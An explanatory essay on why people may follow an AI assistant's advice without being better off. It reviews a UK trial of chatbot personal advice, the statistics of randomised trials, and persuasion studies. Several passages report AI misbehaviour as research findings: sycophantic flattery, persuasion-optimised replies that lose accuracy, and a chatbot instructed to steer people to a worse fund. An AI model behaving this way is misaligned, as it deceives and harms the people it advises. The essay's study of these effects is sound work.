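# When people follow an AI assistant's advice more but are no better off

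## Following advice, benefiting from it, and how trials tell them apart

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude what to do about a strained friendship. The assistant suggests that she write to her friend, apologise for a trip she cancelled and propose a walk. She sends the message and they go for the walk, but a month later she is no happier than before.

She followed the advice, meaning that she did what it recommended. She benefited only if an outcome she has reason to care about (her mood, her health, the friendship itself) turned out better than it would have without the advice. The gap arises when, across a large number of people, following increases but benefit does not.

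Medicine has its own terms for following advice. The oldest is compliance, which the review *Compliance with anthelmintic treatment in the neglected tropical diseases control programmes* defines in the usual way, as how far a person's behaviour "coincides with medical or health advice". Adherence adds a condition. In the World Health Organization's definition, which *Therapeutic Adherence of People with Mental Disorders* sets out, the behaviour has to match recommendations that the patient and the provider agreed. Concordance means the agreement itself, and Codina (2024), in *Can We Talk about Concordance?*, prefers it because "comply" implies that patients take orders. In interviews for *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, gastroenterology staff widely regarded compliance as outdated and paternalistic, accepted adherence most readily and rarely used concordance. Every definition of compliance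 also assumes, according to *You can lead a horse to the water…*, that medical advice is good for the patient or that a rational patient would follow it exactly. That assumption is in doubt when the advice comes from an AI assistant. Adherence does not quite fit either, because the woman did not agree a plan with anyone. "Following" means only that she read a suggestion and took it up.

### How many people ask

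Cases like hers are common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots. One adult in five uses them for medical advice, the same share for diet and fitness information, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. "Health information" covers more than "medical advice", which probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys.

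Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Within that group, 67% had used AI for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for finances, 39% for career or education and 31% for family issues.

Developers can use conversation logs to measure how often people ask an AI for advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, which left about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, someone asked what they specifically should do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of those requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

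*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Yet when Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether the tools help or hurt their happiness, 74% said neither, 16% said they help and 9% said they hurt. The two results are compatible, since a person can find an answer useful without feeling happier. But neither result measures benefit, because to answer accurately, respondents would have to know how things would have gone without the chatbot.

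### Why both need a comparison group

The same difficulty applies to the woman and her friend. Her unchanged mood does not show that the advice failed, because without the message the friendship might have ended and left her feeling worse. An improvement would not have shown that the advice worked, either, because people tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, and things often get better from there on their own. The benefit of the advice is the difference between how she felt that month and how she would have felt without it, and only the first can be observed.

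Researchers randomly assign people either to receive advice or to go without it, with the second group serving as the comparison group. Because only chance determines who is in each group, researchers can use the comparison group's average result to estimate how the advised group would have done without advice.

A comparison group is also needed to measure how much an assistant's advice changes what people do, though this is easier to overlook. Even if three-quarters of people do what an assistant recommended, it may have had little influence, because much everyday advice is to do things people were already about to do, such as going to bed earlier or talking to their manager. Some of them had also heard the same advice elsewhere. Anthropic found that 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, and it acknowledges that transcripts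 cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Unlike transcripts, a trial from November 2026 included a comparison group that received no advice. In the trial, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. They were randomly assigned to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how they divided the money. However, the trial had only about 150 people per condition, too few to detect a small change. Advised participants also stated a provisional choice before the chat, and anyone reluctant to abandon that choice would have been harder to influence.

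People in the comparison group can also use AI when they are supposed to go without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, lists this among the threats to a sound result. The threat is real because half of US adults use chatbots, and someone who is supposed to manage without advice can open ChatGPT on their own phone. Such use makes the two groups more alike, so it tends to shrink the measured differences in following advice and in benefiting from it.

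### From the offer to the outcome

Two quantities link advice to results. The effect of the offer is the average difference between everyone offered advice and everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they followed it. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. The effect among those moved is the average effect of the action on people who took it only because of the advice, and its technical name is the complier average causal effect. A simple relation connects them:

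**effect of the offer = (share of people moved to act) × (effect among those moved) + direct effect of the conversation**

The direct effect is whatever the conversation does to people apart from any action they take because of it. It might comfort them or remind them of a problem they had managed to stop thinking about.

*Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* (Seuc, Peregoudov and colleagues, 2013) derives the first part of the formula. People fall into four groups according to what they would do with and without the advice: some act only if advised, some act either way, some never act, and some act only if not advised. The effect of the offer is the average effect across the four groups, weighted by their size. If the advice puts nobody off, the last group is empty. If the conversation also does nothing for people whose behaviour it leaves unchanged, those who act either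 way and those who never act contribute zero. The effect of the offer is then the share of people moved to act, multiplied by the average effect on them. If the conversation instead adds some fixed amount to everyone's score, that amount is the last term of the formula.

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 1,000 people to receive advice and 1,000 to receive none. In the advised group 750 people act, compared with 550 in the other group. It would be accurate to report that 75% of the advised people followed the advice. But random assignment made the groups alike, so about 550 of those 750, nearly three-quarters, would have acted anyway. The advice therefore changed what about 200 people did, or 0.2 of the advised group. If acting adds 0.5 points on a ten-point wellbeing scale for those 200, and the conversation has no direct effect, the average gain across the advised group is 0.2 × 0.5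 = 0.1 points.

Researchers can also work backwards from a trial's results. If the average gain is 0.1 and the share of people moved by the advice is 0.2, dividing the first by the second gives an average gain of 0.5 among those moved. But researchers can't identify those 200 people, who look exactly like the 550 others who acted. Comparing followers with non-followers inside the advised group doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differ in other ways that affect how they fare.

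*Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* points out that the effect of the offer may suit a policy decision but misrepresent the effect of the treatment itself. A company deciding whether to offer an assistant to millions of people needs the effect of the offer, which is 0.1. The 0.5 is closer to what the woman deciding whether to send her message needs, though it describes only people who would act if advised to but not otherwise.

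The division is only as good as its assumptions, the first of which is that advice never makes anyone less likely to do what it recommends. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) adapts these ideas to professionals who receive recommendations from an algorithm. It calls a decision "yielding" when the person gives way to the recommendation and "contrarian" when the recommendation leads them to do the opposite. Contrarian decisions are easy to imagine in private life too. An assistant might advise someone to phone a friend and list things to consider first, and the person, who was about to call anyway, might put it off after reading the list.

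The calculation also requires the action to be the same in both groups. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial that does not meet this condition, because its comparison group chatted about hobbies and followed advice about those.

Drug trials can hide from participants which treatment they are getting. Seuc and colleagues discuss a trial of calcium supplements designed so that women take either calcium or a dummy tablet without knowing which. The women therefore can't react against calcium in particular or feel encouraged by receiving it. A trial of conversations about a friend can't be hidden in this way, because there is no dummy version of the conversation and people know whether they have had one.

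### What a measured gain of zero could mean

Suppose the trial in which 750 people acted in one group and 550 in the other finds no difference in average wellbeing a month later. The simplest explanation is that acting had no effect on the 200 people who acted because of the advice. The average difference would also be zero if acting helped 100 of them by half a point and hurt the other 100 by the same amount. In that case, the assistant failed to distinguish the people its advice would help from those it would hurt.

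Another possibility is that acting helped all 200 by half a point, while the conversation itself left everyone 0.1 points worse off by making them dwell on the problem. The average effect is then 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0. This direct effect of the conversation harms all 1,000 people, but only 200 benefit from acting, so a harm one-fifth the size of the benefit is enough to cancel it. An analyst who forgot the direct effect and divided zero by 0.2 would wrongly conclude that the action was worthless. A third group that has the conversation but receives no recommendation would help to expose the mistake.

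Contrarians can also produce an average effect of zero. Suppose the advice led 300 people to act and deterred 100 who would otherwise have acted, which leaves the same difference of 200. If the 300 gained 0.5 points each and the 100 lost 1.5 points each by not acting, the total gain and the total loss are both 150 points, so the average does not change.

A trial can also find no difference because the comparison group acted on something else that helped. If 550 of its members took up a hobby and gained 0.5 points each, the average gain across the group would be 0.275 points. If the 750 people who acted on personal advice gained about 0.37 points each, the average across their group would also be 0.275. The trial would find no difference, even though both groups were better off than people left alone would have been.

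The trial may instead have been too small to detect a benefit. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a plausible assumption, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has a 95% margin of error of about 0.18 points either way. It would have about a one in five chance of detecting a true average gain of 0.1 points. Raising that chance to four in five would take around 6,300 people per group, or more than 10,000 under the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI, a p-value below 0.005. Because the advice changed what only a fifth of people did, the margin of error for the effect on those people is five times as wide. A measured average effect of zero is therefore compatible with a benefit of nearly 0.9 points for those who acted because of the advice.

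### Why this is a question about alignment

Alignment, in AI research, is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want from it. An aligned advice assistant pursues what serves the user, not a measurable stand-in for it. Whether users follow the advice is a tempting stand-in because a developer can measure it within days, while measuring benefit takes a comparison group and often months. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate outcome" for an easily measured result that takes the place of the one that matters. A trial that established only that 200 more people acted would give "a credible answer to the wrong question", as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts it. The same guidelines cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less valid once it becomes a target. Developers set targets of this general kind when they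 train a model on human feedback, which adjusts it towards replies that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Anthropic acknowledges that its own assistant, if it agrees too readily, may tell people what they want to hear in the moment and jeopardise their long-term wellbeing.

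## The UK trial of personal advice from chatbots

The clearest example is a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, most of them said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to a chatbot about their hobbies.

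The November 2025 version of the paper covers 2,302 UK adults, who all talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2026 version covers 6,474 and adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its main figures appear in a Japanese news article, 山下 (2026), *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, and in a longer summary on a Japanese website, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026). The larger sample very probably includes the original 2,302 people, so the newer version extends the first trial rather than independently replicating it.

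| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
| Followed advice in the hobby group | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Well-being just after the chat, compared with the hobby group | Lower | Lower |
| Well-being two to three weeks later, compared with the hobby group | No different | No different |
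| Replies judged potentially harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| People who would have seen at least one such reply | 22 (0.96%) | 73 (1.13%) |

### How the trial worked

The design details come from the 2025 version. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the sample broadly matched the UK census. Each participant chose health, relationships or careers and answered 16 questions about possible problems in that area, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or were overdue for promotion. They were then randomly assigned to one of nine groups of about 250 people.

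Eight of the groups discussed a personal problem, and they differed only in the instructions GPT-4o received. The researchers varied three things, each in two forms, which gives eight combinations:

- **Safety.** The short form told the model to keep the user safe. The long form also told it to make decisions together with the user, stick to evidence-based advice, check whether a suggestion might be dangerous for this particular person, and refer them to an expert where necessary.
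- **Actionability.** One form told the model to behave like a good friend and give any kind of advice. The other told it to behave like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician and give specific steps, such as an activity to do or a habit to build.
- **Personal information.** Half the groups talked to a model that had their demographic details and questionnaire scores. The other half talked to one that did not, although it still knew which problem they had chosen and what they had written about it.

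The second of these changed both the model's role and the kind of advice it gave, so a difference between the two forms would have been hard to interpret. The trial found no difference between them in how much people followed the advice or in their well-being.

The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest. Earlier studies had found that talking to a chatbot can temporarily lift people's mood whatever the topic, and Luettgau and colleagues wanted to separate that lift from any benefit of discussing a problem. The researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, at similar rates in every group, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

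### How many people followed the advice

In the 2025 version, people who had discussed a problem were 16 percentage points more likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice than people who had discussed a hobby (95% interval: 10 to 22 points). The difference is larger in the 2026 figures, at between 19 and 24 points.

More than half the hobby group reported acting on their chatbot's advice, which is surprisingly high given that nobody had instructed it to give any. It still gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in the 2025 version. The trial therefore compares two kinds of advice, and without a group that received none, it can't show how many people would have acted without advice.

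Some of the difference might also come from the amount of advice. Conversations about problems contained far more suggestions than conversations about hobbies, and the analysis recorded following advice only as yes or no, so people who received more suggestions had more chances to say yes. Among people who discussed problems, those whose chatbots gave denser advice were more likely to report following it, but the researchers did not randomize density and caution against a causal reading.

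The trial also relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which nobody checked. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The lottery experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* gives some reason to take this seriously, because it showed that people can be impressed by an AI's advice without detectably changing what they do. But giving away a prize is unlike going for more walks, so that experiment does not refute the 75% figure.

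The share of people who followed the chatbot's advice was lower for each topic than it was overall, which is odd. In the 2026 version, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 70.9% followed advice about health, 64.5% about relationships and 61.4% about work, against an overall range of 75–79%. The 2025 version has the same discrepancy (73.0%, 70.5% and 64.8%, against 75.6% overall). The most likely explanation is that the overall figure leaves some people out, perhaps those who said the chatbot had given them no advice. If so, the true difference between the groups is probably larger than 16 points, because more people in the hobby group would have received no advice.

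### Serious problems and high stakes

Most participants followed the chatbot's advice even when they described their problem as very severe. The researchers measured severity by combining the participant's own rating with one from a language model that read the transcript. In the 2025 version, people with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, and those with very severe problems were the least likely, at 62%. The corresponding figure in the 2026 version is 64%.

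To measure the stakes of the advice, the researchers had a language model pick out the most important recommendation in each conversation and rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. In the 2025 version, the stakes had no detectable relationship with whether people followed the advice. In the 2026 version, people were slightly less likely to follow advice on more important matters, but more than 65% still followed advice with high or very high stakes.

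Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, and that developers therefore need to build in safeguards. Safeguards may well be needed, but these results are weak evidence that users judge poorly. The severity of a user's problem was only weakly correlated (0.18) with the stakes of the advice. For example, a chatbot might suggest that someone with a serious illness call the doctor, which is easy and sensible to do.

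Following advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, even when the stakes are high. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so the researchers would have needed to know which advice was right to measure it. They screened the advice for harm but did not otherwise grade its quality. Most participants also raised relatively low-stakes issues, which left few high-stakes cases to learn from.

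### Personal information, surprise and flattery

The researchers varied three things in the 2025 version, and only personal information affected how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for this difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible. The effect could also be larger in everyday use, where an assistant may remember months of conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) and other studies of personalisation examine this possibility.

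The trial's other findings about who followed the advice are correlations. People who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report having done so. People who found the advice surprising were also more likely to follow it. Perhaps they had not already considered and rejected it, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The researchers found no detectable relationship between the overall sycophancy score and whether people followed the advice. In an unplanned analysis of the score's parts, they found that flattery and replies that seemed designed to win the user's approval were each related to following the advice. Flattery may not be the cause, since someone who is already enthusiastic about a plan may draw more praise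 from the chatbot and also be more likely to carry the plan out.

Younger people, religious people and those who used chatbots more often also reported following more of the advice. Luettgau and colleagues do not know why. These groups may trust AI more, or they may bring it problems that are easier to act on.

### What happened to well-being

The researchers measured well-being with questionnaires totalling 90 items on mood, anxiety, depression, physical symptoms, work and social life. They combined the answers into a single score. One unit of this score is roughly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Participants answered before the chat, straight after it and at the follow-up.

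Straight after the chat, scores rose in both groups, but by less among people who had discussed a problem. In the 2025 version, their scores were 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (interval 0.03 to 0.15). The paper's abstract describes this as advice temporarily reducing well-being, which is true only in comparison with the hobby group. By the follow-up, both groups were roughly back to where they had started, and the difference had shrunk to −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that the 2026 version again found no lasting advantage from discussing a problem with any of the three models. This consistency makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of GPT-4o, though newer models have since replaced all three and may give better advice.

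At the follow-up, the researchers asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, and the two groups gave about the same answers.

In the 2025 version, people who followed personal advice had improved more by the follow-up than people who did not, by 0.11. The difference in the hobby group was 0.17, and the intervals for the two figures overlap widely. If acting on personal advice were especially valuable, this difference should have been larger in the groups that received it. Following almost any suggestion may do people some good. It may also be that people who were already motivated to change their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to improve, a bias that medical researchers know well from studies of adherence.

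The paper's title claims that following AI advice "does not improve" well-being, which is more than the trial can show. Every participant had a chat, so the researchers could only compare conversations about a problem with conversations about a hobby. Well-being returned to baseline in both groups, and the simplest reading is that neither kind of conversation did any lasting good. But if well-being would otherwise have fallen over those weeks for reasons unrelated to the trial, both might have helped.

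A score this broad could also miss benefits. If a chatbot helps someone settle a dispute with their manager, most of their answers about sleep, symptoms and friendships may stay the same. People's scores at different points in the trial correlated at 0.89 or above, so participants kept nearly the same positions relative to one another. Some advice also takes longer than three weeks to help. For example, a person who starts applying for jobs in July may not have a better one until the autumn.

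The 2025 version reports one exception to the lack of benefit. People whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 standard deviations higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.08. This comparison is cleaner than the main one because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem. But the difference is unlikely to be due to more people following the advice. Only about 4% more people acted on it when the chatbot had their personal information, so each of them would have had to gain about 0.05 ÷ 0.04, or 1.25 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a single conversation. More likely, the advice suited people better, or the conversation itself was less unpleasant. Luettgau and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, because even with personal information people did no better than the hobby group.

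### How large a benefit the trial leaves open

The advice could have benefited the people it moved to act, even though the overall difference was only −0.02. Dividing that difference by the share of people who acted because of the advice, under the same assumptions as in the previous section, gives a rough idea of how large the benefit could be.

With the 2025 figures, the share moved is 0.756 − 0.595, or about 0.16. Dividing the estimate of −0.02 by 0.16 gives about −0.13, and dividing the ends of its interval gives −0.07 ÷ 0.16 = −0.44 and 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25. So on these assumptions, acting on the advice could have made people worse off by up to 0.44 standard deviations or better off by up to 0.25. The trial therefore does not exclude a benefit of 0.25, which is small but worthwhile by the usual conventions in psychology.

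The calculation is only an illustration, because the two groups followed different advice. What it needs is the share of people who took a step on their problem because of the chatbot, and the trial did not measure that. The result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share moved to act | Lowest effect per person moved | Highest effect per person moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.40 | 0.80 |
| 16% | −0.44 | 0.25 |
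| 40% | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| 75.6% | −0.09 | 0.05 |

If nobody who followed the advice would have acted without it (the last row), the trial rules out all but a tiny advantage over the hobby chat. If nearly all of them would have acted anyway (the first row), the trial provides almost no evidence on whether the advice was good for the few who acted because of it.

Two other assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the conversation had no direct effect. People who discussed a problem felt worse than the hobby group straight afterwards. If a deficit of 0.04 had lasted until the follow-up, the central estimate per person moved would change from −0.13 to (−0.02 + 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.13. The second is that hobby advice did not help the people who followed it. If it did help them, the trial understates the benefit of personal advice compared with doing nothing.

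The interval is also wide for a sample of 2,302, because only about one participant in nine was in the hobby group, or around 240 people by the follow-up, and the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. Splitting the same people evenly between personal problems and hobbies would have made the interval more than a third narrower. The researchers needed the eight groups to compare the different instructions, but dividing participants this way made the main comparison less precise.

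The larger sample in the 2026 version should narrow the interval for the difference in well-being by about 40%, if the researchers kept the same proportions. With a difference in following of 19 to 24 points, the interval for the effect per additional person who followed the advice would then extend about 0.15 either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.35 using the 2025 figures. That would rule out a moderate benefit if the estimate stayed near zero, though the problem of comparing two kinds of advice would remain.

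### Harm to individuals

Some people can get much worse even when the average is near zero. In the 2025 version, the researchers checked for this with two short questionnaires on depression and anxiety that have established thresholds for clinical concern. They counted people who crossed a threshold between the start of the trial and the follow-up, and people whose score rose by at least two points, which they treated as a meaningful worsening.

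Around 6–8% of participants in each group deteriorated by these measures. The rate was much the same among people who had talked about their hobbies, so there is no sign that discussing a problem with the chatbot caused the deterioration. But the hobby group had only about 240 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. The trial could therefore have missed a rise from 7% to 9%, which would matter a great deal across millions of users.

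The participants also had more protection than ordinary users do. Luettgau and colleagues worked with clinicians, career coaches and counsellors to build a dataset of harmful and harmless advice, and trained a small language model on it to check each reply before the participant saw it. When the checker flagged a reply, the system discarded it and generated another. In the 2025 version, the researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand to rule out false alarms, and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. That figure excludes any harmful replies the checker missed. The experts often disagreed about how harmful advice was, so the boundary between harmful and harmless advice is uncertain.

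In the 2026 version, the share of potentially harmful replies was more than three times as high, but the share of people who would have seen one barely rose. Unless the researchers changed how they counted, the harmful replies must have been concentrated in a small number of conversations. This makes the low average less reassuring, because a person whose conversation goes wrong may receive several bad replies in a row.

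The filter probably does not explain why well-being failed to improve, since it would have changed the advice for only about one person in a hundred. It matters more for interpreting the absence of harm. Filtered advice did no detectable harm to people who were mostly well, but the trial provides little evidence about how unfiltered advice would affect people in crisis.

### Longer use and people in distress

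The study paid each participant to have one conversation. Advice may do more good or harm to someone who opens a chatbot because they cannot stop worrying, and that person may come back every night. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single session with a general sample partly for ethical reasons, and they warn against applying the results to vulnerable people or prolonged use.

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, ran a randomised trial of an AI-powered mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. The app improved their mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations over six months. These women had more room to improve than the UK participants, and they used a product designed for mental health over a much longer period. Any of these differences could explain the better result, so the two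 trials do not contradict each other.

Repeated conversations with a general chatbot can also do harm, depending on how it behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that addresses two of the UK trial's main limits. It randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers recorded what they did because of the advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

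The group without an AI lets researchers test whether the conversations were better than nothing, which the UK trial could not do. But that group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, while the others also spent 12 sessions thinking about their personal lives. Researchers would need another group that spent the same time writing about its problems without an AI to separate the effect of the AI's advice from that of the reflection.

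## What makes people act on an assistant's advice

Most people in the UK trial followed the chatbot's advice, but we can learn little from the trial about why. Other researchers have randomly varied what an AI does in a conversation, such as how many facts it offers, whether it gives reasons and how much it knows about the user. Most of them measured opinions, usually by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement before and after the chat. Only a few measured actions, such as a paid choice or a donation. Someone can be convinced that they should apologise to a friend and still never do it, so a large effect on opinions need not mean a large effect on actions.

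### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Making advice more convincing helps people only if the advice is good. Researchers who study appropriate reliance therefore need two rates: the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Either rate alone can mislead, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

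Imagine an assistant that gives 900 people good advice and 100 people bad advice. People follow 70% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so 630 people follow good advice and 40 follow bad advice. The developer then makes the assistant more convincing, and both rates rise by ten percentage points. Now 720 people follow good advice and 50 follow bad advice, so the share of people who follow the assistant's advice has risen from 67% to 77%. But if following good advice raises a person's wellbeing by one point and following bad advice lowers it by nine, the 90 extra good decisions and the 10 extra bad ones cancel out, and people are no better off on average.

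A change that helped people tell right advice from wrong would avoid this problem. But when the advice is about a personal problem, as in the UK trial, researchers seldom know which advice was right.

### A choice between a better and a worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this difficulty by using a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, a contribution of 50 units is worth (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units after fees in Fund A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in Fund B. Growth multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so Fund A is better for anyone investing less than about 67 units per period, and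 Fund B for anyone investing more, however the index performs.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then argued for one of the funds, which the researchers had picked at random. Participants did not know the chatbot had been told to promote that fund. In other groups, the chatbot appeared as the bank's own assistant, or a human adviser promoted a fund and earned a commission if the participant chose it.

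| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

People accepted the chatbot's advice 87% of the time when it was right and rejected it only 34% of the time when it was wrong. Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so right advice raised that share by nearly 24 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 29.

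Based on these figures, if such a chatbot recommended the better fund with probability *q*, the percentage of people choosing that fund would be 34.4 + 52.8*q*. This exceeds 63.7, the share without a chatbot, only when *q* is above about 0.55, so a chatbot that guessed would leave people slightly worse off than no chatbot. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so the harm came from its instructions.

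Participants in the bank version knew that the bank stood to gain from their choice, though not which fund it preferred, and they followed the chatbot just as readily. Being able to choose well without help didn't protect people much either. Among people for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot argued against it. Some of those who chose it without advice may just have been picking the lower percentage fee, a habit that is easy to argue someone out of.

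This experiment measured what people did with real money at stake, but the amount was very small. Under the paper's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost a participant less than ten pence on average, so few people had much reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. They might take more care over a pension, although participants in the UK trial followed high-stakes advice nearly as often as other advice.

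### Dense information and training for persuasion

The best-tested way to make an AI more persuasive is to have it fill the conversation with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade nearly 77,000 UK adults of assigned positions on 707 political issues. They measured how far agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values, which persuasion theorists often recommend, worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

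The researchers also trained a separate model, on about 56,000 earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points for open models that had only basic chat training. It added about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4o, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The method closely resembles training on human feedback, but it aims to change people's minds rather than earn high ratings.

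Both methods made the AI less accurate. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, a fact-checking model rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims accurate, down from 78%, even though the instruction was to use high-quality facts. Choosing replies for persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI probably made false claims because it ran out of accurate ones while making more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. Newer models know more and may make fewer errors when making claims at the same rate.

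These experiments can't measure the two rates of appropriate reliance, because nobody can mark a position on taxation right or wrong. But the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions, and dense information made their arguments more persuasive on average across them. An assistant that gave advice the same way would probably get people to accept more of its bad suggestions as well as more of its good ones. The effects on opinion also partly faded, with about 40% of GPT-4o's remaining a month later.

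Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of information by limiting how much the AI could supply. Without limits, the AI moved political opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised with a coaching tool built around the same AI. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 51 words and a wait of about 92 seconds before each, its lead fell to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the limits reduced both length and speed, the result does not prove that the number of facts explains the AI's lead, but it makes it unlikely that the AI won by choosing its words better.

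The same team also measured whether people acted, and found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to the charity Save the Children. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, talking to ChatGPT did not change how much of a prize people gave away. Both results may hold because the fundraising AI pushed everyone in the same direction, while an assistant that people consult for advice may encourage some of them to give more and others to keep more, which would leave the average unchanged.

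### Reasons, reputation and confident wording

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people make only limited use of the reasons given for advice, even though checking those reasons should help them tell good advice from bad. In one experiment, 663 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after learning that it would sell for $300 online. An AI recommended the selfish option. It gave some participants sensible reasons, merely restated the dilemma for others, and gave the rest absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price.

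A recommendation without reasons moved people's judgments about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Adding sensible reasons made no detectable difference, while absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to the recommendation itself.

Such a check catches nonsense, but wrong advice from a modern assistant usually comes with plausible reasons and would pass. The experiment didn't test this directly, since every group got the same recommendation and only the justification varied. It also measured opinions about what a character in a story should do, which participants could change without consequences for themselves.

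The result seems to conflict with the finding that facts persuade, but the AI in the dilemma experiment gave four sentences of reasons, while the political models could make dozens of claims. People arguing about immigration or defence may also lack relevant facts, whereas most people already know the arguments for and against breaking a promise to an uncle.

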